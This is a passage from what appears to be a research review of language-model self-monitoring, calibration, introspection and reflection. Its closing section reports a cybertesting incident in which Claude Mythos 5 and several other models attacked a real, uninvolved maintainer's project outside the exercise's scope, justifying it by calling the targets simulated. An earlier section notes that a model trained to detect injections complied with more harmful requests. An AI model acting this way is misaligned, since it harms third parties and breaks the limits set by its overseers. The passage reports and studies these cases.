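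A signal that works in every subject might only reflect which questions are hard for language models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, on subjects including general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. On factual questions, a single scale of difficulty accounted for most of the pattern in their replies. The models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said they couldn't answer it.

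Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If both models can judge their own abilities, Claude should tend to do better than Gemini on questions that Claude predicts it can answer and Gemini predicts it can't. They found almost no such tendency after adjusting for one model being better overall. A model's self-assessment predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted the model's own.

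Mathematics appeared to be an exception only because reasoning models worked out the problems when asked whether they could solve them. They learned whether they could solve a problem by trying to solve it, much as the models in Binder's study may have predicted their answers by computing them.

The models' overconfidence carried over between tasks better than their self-knowledge did. Their rates of saying yes had a typical correlation of about 0.5 across several versions of the question on a mathematics benchmark and a general-knowledge benchmark. Mazancieux and colleagues note that people's general level of confidence also tends to persist from one task to the next.

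These results limit what one can conclude from models' stated confidence. They don't rule out a signal in the hidden states that is more specific to each model, because a yes or no is a crude measure that may leave out much of what the network computes. In fact, on three of the six benchmarks, a simple program using surface features of the models' written reasoning predicted success better than the models' final yes or no did.

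### Training models to predict their accuracy

Yax and colleagues looked for transfer in the hidden states. As described earlier, their trained models' predictions followed accuracy on topics close to the training data. On more distant topics, the predictions followed output consistency, meaning how strongly the model favours one option. To see how far each signal extended, the researchers trained each of their ten models on five question sets separately: two of arithmetic, two of general academic questions, and one of medical questions. They held back whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, and tested every trained model on the held-back part of all five sets.

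For each test they calculated

Δ*r* = correlation of predictions with accuracy − correlation of predictions with consistency

A positive result means that the predictions followed accuracy more closely, and a negative one means that they followed consistency.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average Δ*r* |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic or medical questions | −0.14 |
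| Academic or medical questions | All five sets | −0.13 |

The arithmetic result shows less generality than it first appears to, because the test problems were very similar to the training problems. The models were tested on easy multiplication, which they had never trained on, but they had trained on easy addition and harder multiplication. When the same models moved to academic or medical questions, their predictions went back to following consistency.

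Yax and colleagues found the same pattern among individual questions. The further a question was in meaning from the training data, the more closely the models' predictions followed consistency instead of accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). On academic and medical questions, the predictions began to follow consistency early in training. They later matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the topics the researchers had held back.

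#### Why confident errors go unnoticed

Consistency is useful because a capable model is usually right when it strongly favours an answer. But a model can favour a wrong answer just as strongly, and a monitor that relies only on consistency can't distinguish these errors from correct answers. If a model strongly favours its answers to 100 questions and gets 85 right, the best this monitor can do is rate every answer as 85 per cent likely to be right, including the 15 that are wrong.

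Qwen3.5-9B's overconfidence on medical questions fits this. It never put its chance of answering correctly below 25 per cent, the rate for random guessing, although its true chance was often close to zero.

Training a model on the answers in a new field could correct some of these errors, but the model would then rely on its record in that field. Yax and colleagues doubt that the signal itself can improve much, because a false claim in the training text can leave a model in the same internal state as a true one. They cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they had seen also followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

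The models in this experiment answered without written reasoning. A model that reasons in writing can sometimes catch a confident error by trying a second method, as with 17 × 24, but a second method is harder to find for an isolated fact, such as the year a bishop died.

### Rating an answer and comparing two questions

Steyvers and colleagues varied the type of judgement as well as the subject. They trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question and stated its confidence between 0 and 1. In the other, it saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. A person with a single sense of their own confidence could use it for both tasks.

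To find out how confident the model should be, the researchers had it answer each question ten times and counted how often it gave its most common answer. They checked how often answers with that count were right. If, for instance, the model was right only 35 per cent of the time on academic questions where it gave the same answer eight times out of ten, it learned to state a confidence of about 0.35 for such questions. For the comparison task, it learned to choose the question with the higher count.

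GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC rose by an average of 0.17 in subjects that the training covered. The next table shows its AUROC for stated confidence in three new subjects.

| New subject | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

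Training models to state their confidence helped in new subjects, though the average gain was only 0.05. It didn't help them compare questions, and training on comparisons didn't help them state their confidence. Training on both tasks worked best for GPT-4.1 mini. Joint training also made Llama better at stating its confidence, but slightly worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone.

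Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines instead of two ways to express one signal. But the models may already have had a common signal, and the training may only have taught them to convert it into a number or into a choice between two questions. This is plausible because both tasks used targets derived from the same counts. The researchers leave open whether joint training changes the signal or the model's ability to express it.

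Another of their experiments fits the findings of Yax and colleagues. When they trained GPT-4.1 mini to state the raw counts without converting them into accuracy, its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones just as well but were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.31 on academic questions instead of 0.05. The count measures consistency, which seems to be useful in every subject. The conversion depends on how often consistent answers are right in a given subject, so a model has to learn it again for each one. Training with the conversion improved the model's calibration in medicine and law but worsened it on common misconceptions, where many people confidently give the same wrong answer.

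### Is there a common signal inside the network?

Liu and colleagues leave open whether a single global mechanism is at work. One candidate for a global signal is consistency, which Yax and colleagues could read from the middle of the network as well as the end. Other researchers have looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates truth from error across all subjects.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained to recognise truthful answers on one task generally failed on others. It also found that different tasks used largely separate parts of the hidden states, although some pairs of tasks had more in common, and probes transferred better between them.

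Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained truthfulness probes on Llama 3.3 70B's hidden states for five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical claims. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but such probes mostly failed to detect when the model had changed its answer to please a user (AUROC of about 0.55). A single probe trained on all the data worked on everything, so there was a general truthfulness direction that the narrower probes had not captured.

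Their study also shows why two probes can look unrelated and still do the same job. The usual way to compare directions *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, which treats all directions in the network's hidden states alike. Ying and colleagues weighted the comparison by how much the hidden states actually vary:

weighted cosine = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / (√(*a*ᵀΣ*a*) × √(*b*ᵀΣ*b*))

Here Σ is the covariance of the hidden states. Suppose each state has only two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 0.01. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) seem almost opposed, with an ordinary cosine of −0.8. Their weighted cosine is 0.998, because they differ only in the second number, which barely varies. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

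A model may not use a general direction that researchers can find in it. When Ying and colleagues pushed hidden states along directions specific to one kind of statement, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but pushing along the general direction made the model slightly worse. Recognising that a statement is true also differs from monitoring one's own answers. If a model has learned a false claim as firmly as a true one, a probe for what the model treats as true will probably miss the error.

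*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found better transfer. Its probes, trained on mathematics and academic questions, also worked on trivia, with an average accuracy of 0.81 in Qwen models. But they classified how a prompt framed a question, not whether the model's answer was right. The trivia prompts used the same templates as the training prompts, so the probes may have detected only familiar wording.

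Researchers could get stronger evidence by changing a confidence signal found in one kind of task and looking for effects in another. A good candidate would be Kumaran and colleagues' vector, which made Gemma less likely to abstain from answering factual questions. Researchers could add it while the model is writing a program or checking a contract, with no option to abstain. If the model then reviewed its work less often, and a random vector of the same size did not have this effect, the same signal would probably regulate its behaviour in all of these tasks.

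## Is self-monitoring a side effect of training?

How models learned to monitor themselves may affect how far that ability carries over between tasks. Developers mostly train models to predict text and to give answers that people or software will score highly. A model that doubts an answer or rechecks a calculation could have learned to do so in three ways.

A model that seems to monitor itself could be imitating people. Forum posts and worked solutions are full of remarks like "wait, that can't be right", and a model can learn to write them like any other text. Self-monitoring could also be a by-product of training, since a model that notices an error in a calculation is better at predicting the next line and at reaching the right answer. Or researchers could have trained the model to monitor itself by rewarding correct reports about its own states.

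| Account | When self-monitoring should appear | What it should respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | once the training text contains examples | situations in which people write such remarks, with or without an error |
| By-product | gradually, as the model gets better at prediction or problem solving | real errors, on tasks where noticing them helps |
| Direct training | with the training that targets it | whatever the training examples have in common |

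The first two accounts are hard to tell apart, because knowing what someone got wrong helps predict what they will write after "wait". On either account, self-monitoring would be a side effect, because training does not reward it directly.

### Planting errors during pre-training

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked for reflection before any post-training. In situational reflection, a model examines reasoning from another source, and in self-reflection, it examines its own. Either kind is explicit if the model writes that something is wrong and addresses it, and implicit if the model reaches the right answer despite the error without mentioning it. A model that ignores the faulty reasoning and solves the problem afresh also counts as reflecting implicitly, so the results for explicit reflection are more informative.

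The test for situational reflection has three steps:

1. The researchers take a problem in mathematics, code, logic or general knowledge, with correct reasoning that leads to the answer.
2. They have software introduce a small error, such as a wrong sum, that leads to a wrong answer.
3. They add the word "Wait," and let the model continue.

The self-reflection test used the model's own failed attempts. Both tests covered 40 copies of OLMo-2 models, saved at different points in pre-training. An early copy, trained on 198 billion tokens, continued one puzzle with "we forgot the cow!" and gave a new answer.

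Testing 40 copies on six sets of problems gave 240 combinations. The models corrected at least one planted error in 231 of these, and at least one of their own errors in 154. The trend is better evidence than these counts, because a single success in a set of problems was enough to count. Accuracy on the planted errors rose with the logarithm of the computing power used for pre-training, with an average correlation of 0.76. For the models' own errors, the correlations in the paper average only about 0.36, although the models became much more likely to say that they had made a mistake.

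The researchers also compared "Wait," with adding nothing and with adding "Wait, I made a mistake". The results fitted a simple formula:

accuracy after "Wait," = *e* × *A*(told) + (1 − *e*) × *A*(untold)

Here *e* is how often the model explicitly reflects, *A*(told) is its accuracy when the text admits a mistake, and *A*(untold) is its accuracy with nothing added. If *e* is 60 per cent and the two accuracies are 70 and 30 per cent, the formula gives 54 per cent. A model that pointed out the error on its own therefore did about as well as one that had been told about it.

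The test's main weakness is that every piece of reasoning contained an error. A model that reported a mistake whenever it read "Wait," would always be right, so the rate of explicit reflection doesn't show whether the model can distinguish good reasoning from bad. The corrected answers are better evidence, and they show that pre-training alone gives a model some ability to recover from errors. This fits the by-product account, though imitation may also have contributed.

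### The "aha moment"

The best-known claim that reflection emerges from reinforcement learning comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it described training a model called R1-Zero directly from a pre-trained model, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The reward was

reward = accuracy + correct format

and included nothing for checking or reconsidering. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and the model's reasoning grew much longer. Partway through training, it began to write "wait" much more often. In one solution it stopped and wrote, "That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek presented this as a strategy that the model had developed by itself. *SRPO* (2025), which describes a related training method, also reports that reflection and backtracking became more frequent during training and interprets them as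 adaptive behaviour.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics problems to the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. They found that it already produced a fair amount of self-reflection. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking." Such passages were more frequent in R1-Zero, so reinforcement learning seems to have amplified an existing behavior.

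They also tested whether answers with reflection were more accurate. They took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared those with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Comparing answers to the same question controls for question difficulty, but a model may still reflect more on attempts that are already going badly.

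Longer reasoning is not clear evidence of reflection either. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that the usual form of the training algorithm divides the reward or penalty for an answer by the answer's length. A penalty of 1 is 0.002 per token for a wrong answer of 500 tokens, but only 0.0002 for one of 5,000. The algorithm therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, which could explain some of the growth in length.

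d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro propose a stricter definition of an aha moment. Earlier versions of the model must have failed at the problem and seldom changed approach on it, and in the current version, attempts with a change of approach must succeed more often than attempts in general. They found hardly any such moments. But their small models improved by only a few percentage points in most tests, so there may have been little insight to find.

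#### Where "wait" comes from

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. The table shows how many models wrote it at least 0.05 times per thousand tokens after training.

| Training | Models that write "wait" | Median per thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a pre-trained model that lacks it | 1 of 18 | 0 |
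| Fine-tuning on written reasoning, from a model that lacks it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

In the first group, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, almost always without the word. Other phrases such as "hmm" or "let me check" did not replace it. In OLMo-3, the word became common during mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training whose data included written reasoning.

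This is strong evidence that models get the word "wait" from their training data. It is weaker evidence of where self-correction comes from, because a model can correct itself without writing the word. In Kou and colleagues' tests, for instance, the finished OLMo-2 7B rarely wrote "wait", although copies saved earlier in training could correct planted errors once researchers supplied the word.

In their most informative experiment, the researchers gave OLMo-3 two versions of the same partial solution, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences.

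| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.77 | 1.29 |

The word was somewhat connected with errors from the start, and reinforcement learning strengthened the connection, though false alarms also increased. The most likely explanation combines the first two accounts. The model learned the word from text, and training on problems then made its use depend more on whether there was an error. An observer could find the same errors by reading the text, so the connection is not evidence of privileged access.

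People also influenced the style of R1, DeepSeek's released model. Before R1's main training, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, and a language model then rewrote more of it, using their versions as examples. As a result, R1's reasoning uses "I" more often than R1-Zero's. DeepSeek warns that this vivid reasoning mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

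### Training introspection directly

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models to report injected concepts. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent of injections, up from 7.9 per cent, and named the concept in 71.2 per cent of cases. None of the models reported an injection when there was none. The test concepts did not appear in the training data, so the models had not simply memorised a list.

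However, the models had learned to recognise a family of directions similar to the training vectors, rather than tampering in general. When the researchers computed the vectors by another method, detection depended on how close their directions were to the originals. Gemma 2 9B detected 91 per cent of vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to the originals, 64 per cent at 0.70, and 1 per cent at 0.29. The training had also taught the models to answer no when the researchers injected random noise, even though injecting noise is a form of tampering.

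Detection didn't help the models resist an injection. Rivera and Africa injected vectors that pushed models towards particular wrong answers to factual questions. This worked 14.1 per cent of the time on the original Gemma and 39.6 per cent on the trained version. The other four models they tested also became more susceptible. Part of the reason is that strong injections often made the original models incoherent, whereas the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

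Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, tested whether such training improves other forms of self-knowledge. They trained Gemma 3 27B to detect injections without naming the concept, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy. But it named only 2.6 per cent of the injected concepts, up from none before training. When they trained it to name concepts as well, it named 84.6 per cent. Neither kind of training reliably improved its ability to think about a concept on request. In a small further test, they asked whether the injected concept was a living thing, and the version trained to name concepts answered "living" for concrete and spears.

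By the five tests, these detectors have privileged access, as Gemma did without such training. However, they fail on control, transfer only to similar cases, and don't show second-order representation. Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. A trained detector can be useful, but reflection would also require the model to evaluate what the detector finds and change its behaviour accordingly.

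#### Explaining one's own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on questions closer to everyday use. One was whether removing a hint from the prompt would change Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question. Another was how replacing part of the model's hidden states would change its answer. The table shows the percentage of fully correct predictions.

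| Question about Qwen | Qwen, trained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Effect of replacing hidden states | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |

After training, Qwen's explanations of itself were better than Llama's explanations of Qwen. But on a third task, describing what a direction in Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states responds to, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 and the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 77.0. As in the earlier comparisons between very similar models, similarity to the model being explained seems to matter more than being that model.

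The explanations also describe the model as it was before this training, because the researchers trained a copy and left the original unchanged. They trained a separate explainer for each kind of question, so the results don't show that learning to answer one kind helps with another. Yax and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained models to predict their own accuracy.

### Does it matter where a capacity came from?

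Self-monitoring can be real even if it is a side effect of training. People can read, although writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have shaped the brain for reading. Thompson and colleagues suggest that even human introspection probably developed because people needed to control their attention. A capacity is real if it does what we say it does, and experiments can test that regardless of how the capacity arose.

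Origin matters more for whether a capacity stays accurate. A child who misreads a word soon finds that the sentence makes no sense, or a teacher corrects them. Pre-training provides a similar correction for one kind of confidence. Suppose that a certain word comes next in a share *q* of similar contexts, and the model gives it a probability *p*. Its average penalty is at least

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

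which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If *q* is 0.7, the penalty is 0.61 for a model that says 0.7 and 0.93 for one that says 0.95. Pre-training therefore rewards calibrated predictions about text, though not about the truth, since a common falsehood in the text also deserves a high probability.

R1-Zero's reward did nothing to keep the model's statements of confidence accurate, because a right answer earned the same reward whether the model had written "I am certain" or "I am guessing". Later training can strengthen or weaken self-monitoring. Macar and colleagues found that the ability to detect injections appears largely with post-training. In Cacioli's pair of Llama models, how informative the model's confidence was varied more by subject in the instruction-tuned version.

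Kou and colleagues showed that later training can completely remove a habit. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 solutions whose sentences began with "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning for correct answers, it never wrote the word in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41 to 77.6 per cent. The same training also removed most uses of a neutral word, "Next", that they had added in the same way, so some of the loss was not specific to "Wait". The experiment doesn't show whether the model also stopped checking its work.

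Training can also damage behaviour that developers want. After Rivera and Africa trained Qwen 2.5 32B to detect injections, it complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests even when nothing was injected, up from 1 per cent. Half of the training examples were ordinary instructions, which the researchers had included to preserve the model's other abilities.

Self-checking is less likely to be lost in this way when it leads to more right answers, because the reward then supports it indirectly. That support weakens as a model gets more answers right on the first try, even though its remaining errors may be the ones that matter most, and it is absent on tasks that nobody can score. Kou and colleagues recommend measuring what "wait" signals separately for each version of a model, and the same precaution makes sense for any form of self-monitoring that training does not reward.

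## Is any of this reflection in the human sense?

Training explains how a model came to check its own work, but philosophers disagree about whether the model is doing what a person does when reflecting. They disagree partly because they dispute how people know their own minds. If people observe their own minds directly, experiments so far have shown nothing close to that in models. If people mostly infer what is in their minds from their own behaviour, language models may already have a crude version of human self-knowledge.

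### A model guesses its own temperature

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call their definition of introspection lightweight. Under this definition, a system introspects if it accurately reports an internal state and that state helped cause the report. The system doesn't need to be conscious or have a direct inner view of the state.

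One of Comșa and Shanahan's examples fails this standard. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a six-line poem about elephants and then, describing its creative process, claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. They conclude that it was copying the way people talk about writing, because the description probably had nothing to do with its actual processing.

The example they accept is the temperature test that Song and colleagues later repeated. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote a sentence about elephants and used it to judge whether its temperature setting was high or low. At a low temperature, which makes word choice more predictable, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, remarked that this was simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high temperature it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents"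 and answered "HIGH". The setting causally influenced the report by affecting the sentence, which in turn affected the model's reasoning about itself.

Comșa and Shanahan chose these examples to explain a concept, not to measure how often such reports are right. An occasional accurate report might still meet their definition, so Song and colleagues' finding that models did no better than guessing doesn't necessarily undermine it. The harder problem is that the chain from a model's internal state to its report passes through a sentence anyone can read. Comșa and Shanahan reply that, on some accounts, people also know their own minds by applying to themselves the methods they use to understand others.

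### Is there anyone there to introspect?

In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova argues that a language model has no lasting subject that could introspect. A fictional character's diary may be full of self-examination, but no one exists who did the examining. Derek Parfit, who doubted that people have a deeper self, still thought that a person persists through overlapping chains of memories, beliefs and desires. According to Zakharova, a chatbot has only a transcript, which software feeds back to it at every turn, and several data centres may share the processing.

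Persistence is too strict a requirement for introspection. A person with severe amnesia, who forgets each conversation within minutes, can still report a headache. Zakharova acknowledges that some people would allow a subject lasting only one forward pass to introspect, and her other objections don't depend on persistence. Comșa and Shanahan had their models write the sentence and the report in a single response partly to avoid the problem of persistence.

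Within a conversation, a model can also draw on more than the transcript. In the forced-word experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, whether Claude Opus 4.1 accepted or disowned a word depended on hidden states from before the word appeared. Normally, though, the text and the weights determine these states, so another copy of the network could recompute them from the transcript.

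*Autoreflection*, by the philosopher Holly Lewis (2026), describes a kind of reflection that doesn't require a self. Lewis calls a system autoreflective if it can recognise that it operates in an environment that acts on it, describe some of its own design or limits, infer something about its current condition, and act on that conclusion. A chatbot character that Lewis created in 2024 didn't meet these criteria. When Lewis pointed out that it couldn't write even the simplest program, it didn't treat this as evidence about itself. Newer agents keep their instructions and memories in files that they read at startup and can edit. Lewis reports that three agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, met all four criteria.

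Anyone with access to the computer can read such files, so they don't give an agent privileged access to anything. But they could serve the same purpose as a person's diary. The lack of a lasting subject therefore doesn't rule out reflection on past conduct, as long as the record survives and the agent uses it.

### Whose state is it?

You can mistake nerves for hunger, but you can't feel hungry and wonder whether the hungry person is somebody else. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Zakharova, drawing on the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, regards it as essential to introspection.

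Gemini's judgement about its temperature lacks this immunity, because the model could have reasoned the same way about a sentence from another system. Zakharova compares the model to someone who rereads their own muddled paragraph and decides that the writer was anxious. They may be right, but a stranger could have reached the same conclusion. She suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than other models' output. Song and colleagues ran a closely related test and found no advantage.

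The objection succeeds against this example, but it doesn't apply to concept injection in the same way because, as Zou and colleagues point out, an injection leaves the visible text unchanged. It is less clear that the resulting reports are about the model itself. Lederman and Mahowald's Qwen model was often just as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself, so its reports leave open which model was disturbed, a question Zakharova thinks introspection should exclude. At some layers, Qwen answered yes more often about itself, which is modest evidence of a signal tied to its own case.

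### More than a thermostat

Zakharova also objects that the lightweight view counts too many things as introspection. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, whose definition resembles Comșa and Shanahan's, say that a system introspects when it represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. But the immune system also monitors and regulates itself, and so does a heating system whose thermostats compare rooms, adjust the temperature and send updates to a phone.

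Kammerer and Frankish could reply that a heating system has no mental states. Zakharova answers that the mechanism might be identical in both cases, which leaves them without an account of what makes self-monitoring introspective. She adds that even Kammerer and Frankish's liberal definition excludes scientists who learn about their own minds by applying a theory to data on their behaviour. By that standard, Gemini's inference from its own sentence isn't introspection either.

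A better reply is to look at what else a system can do with the information. Lewis contrasts a thermometer that only transmits a reading of 45°C with one that rules out sunlight because it is midnight in winter, checks the smoke detector and protects its casing. Similarly, a person who notices they are tired can go to bed, recheck their sums or let someone else drive. This flexibility comes in degrees that experiments can measure. A language model's confidence can affect both what it says about an answer and whether it abstains, so this signal has more uses than a thermostat's, but models often fail to use it.

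### How well do people know themselves?

Human self-knowledge is less reliable than it feels. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

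Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations of their own judgements with guesses by observers who had only read a description of the situation. The explanations and guesses were very similar, so Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on the same common-sense theories about what influences people. This comparison is essentially the test for privileged access, and people often failed it when explaining their judgements.

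Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues later asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice the switch, and many explained why they had preferred that face. Claude did better in the forced-word experiment, though an unrelated word is probably easier to spot than a switched face.

These results narrow the gap between people and models, but only for some kinds of self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know private facts about themselves, such as what they are attending to or feeling, but doubted that they know the causes of their judgements and actions. Even when people guess at their own motives, they have the advantage of using a theory about people. Gemini applied much the same theory to itself and reported reading aloud. A model that has learned about minds mainly from human writing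 will make mistakes of this kind wherever it differs from us.

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues that reflection can be unreliable, like any other mental process, so reflecting on a belief doesn't necessarily make it trustworthy. If we had to check every belief before trusting it, we would also have to check the result of each check, without end. Someone who reviews a biased judgement may find reasons for it and become more certain. Reasoning models can do the same when they review a false claim and defend it.

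Jennifer Nagel, another philosopher, accepts that reflection can mislead but thinks we should work out when it does. Chatbots can also explain themselves, sometimes clarifying what they said and sometimes inventing a story about it. Nagel uses this difference between clarifying and inventing to defend the value of reflection, which she argues helps several agents share the work of solving a complex problem.

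When an engineer explains why a bridge needs a thicker beam, a colleague can find a mistake in the calculation even if the engineer started with a hunch and worked out the argument afterwards. A shopper's explanation for choosing a pair of stockings offers nothing comparable to check. If this is right, a model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is a poor record of what happened inside the network, as long as somebody can check the steps.

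### Standing behind an aim

The chess teacher also asked whether she was pursuing the right goal, which takes more than accurate self-knowledge. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two addicts who both want a drug. One of them also wants not to act on this desire, so he acts against his own will when he gives in. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt thought that caring about this was essential to being a person.

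Christine Korsgaard treats a related idea as central to acting for reasons. A person can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a good reason to act. They endorse the impulse if, after reflection, they approve of acting on it. A desire about another desire need not involve such approval. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, gives the example of someone prone to becoming a compulsive user of social media. This person has a tendency to acquire a tendency, but doesn't think they ought to scroll. By the same reasoning, a program that changes its own habits has not necessarily endorsed the new ones.

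*Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (Rousse, 2026) describes reflection as taking a stand that one can be asked to defend. For example, someone who judges that a food truck is closed makes a claim about the world, and ought to withdraw it if the truck's window opens again. Rousse's conditions include keeping such commitments over time, noticing when they conflict with each other or with new evidence, revising the mistaken ones, and explaining oneself on request.

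On this view, introspection matters less than one might expect. People who are asked whether they believe it is raining usually look out of the window instead of examining their minds. So a system could be poor at detecting its own hidden states and still make up its mind in Rousse's sense. But it would have to give up a claim because the claim had proved mistaken, which Rousse distinguishes from merely changing state in response to new input.

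In Zhang's self-correction tests, forcefully asking models to change their answers led them to abandon more right answers than wrong ones, which looks like a mere change of state. The models that corrected their answers to logic puzzles and kept nearly all their right ones came closer to what Rousse requires. But they did so only within a single task, and nobody tested whether they would stand by the corrected answers later.

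Fleig-Goldstein proposes a condition that researchers could test without finding beliefs inside the network. A system has a meta-reflective capacity towards a goal if, when its internal limits change, it changes its way of thinking so that it keeps performing as well as its resources allow. (The benchmark task called meta-reflection measures something else.) For example, after a sleepless night, a doctor who normally works out doses in her head might use a calculator and ask a nurse to check the results. Adapting this way shows that she is committed to getting the doses right, and the conditions under which she would fail to adapt show how strong that commitment is.

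Researchers could cut the space a language model has for reasoning and see whether it switches to a method better suited to the smaller space. Fleig-Goldstein argues that the capacity to adapt in this way is both necessary and sufficient for commitment to a norm. The claim that it is sufficient is doubtful, because a card cheat with a failing memory might switch to simpler signals to stay as effective as he can be, without believing that he ought to cheat. The test can show how firmly a system pursues a goal, but not whether it has ever questioned the goal.

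### When judgement does not govern action

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model tried to attack a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, while describing the people involved as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. According to AISI (2026), these actions caused no real-world harm.

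Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulator. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the model used to resume its task. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the attack.

With about four additions, the model said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and outside the scope of the exercise. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

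Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it suspected a test more often. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

This may not be weakness of will, although it looks like it. A weak-willed smoker lights a cigarette while thinking that she shouldn't, but Järviniemi and colleagues asked for the model's judgement separately, so the model may have carried on with the attack without making one. The models' written reasoning suggests that two other human failings may be closer comparisons.

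| Human failing | What the person thinks while acting | What the models wrote while attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness of will | "I shouldn't be doing this" | Some considered harm to real people and went on, often after calling the targets simulated |
| Self-deception | "This is fine", for bad reasons | Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the target was simulated |
| Thoughtlessness | Nothing about right or wrong | Depending on the model, 43 to 89 per cent of attacking runs contained no explicit reasoning about harm |

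Mythos 5, for example, took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. It was also more likely to call the maintainer simulated when questioned later in the task, though it had no evidence for this. Its judgement seems to have shifted to fit what it was doing.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. They lacked detailed information about the training, and a model's written reasoning may not show why it acted as it did. Researchers could distinguish the three failings by putting the model's own verdict into its summary before it resumes. If the model then stopped, it had probably failed earlier because it had not considered the question. If it accepted the verdict and attacked anyway, weakness of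 will would be a fair description.

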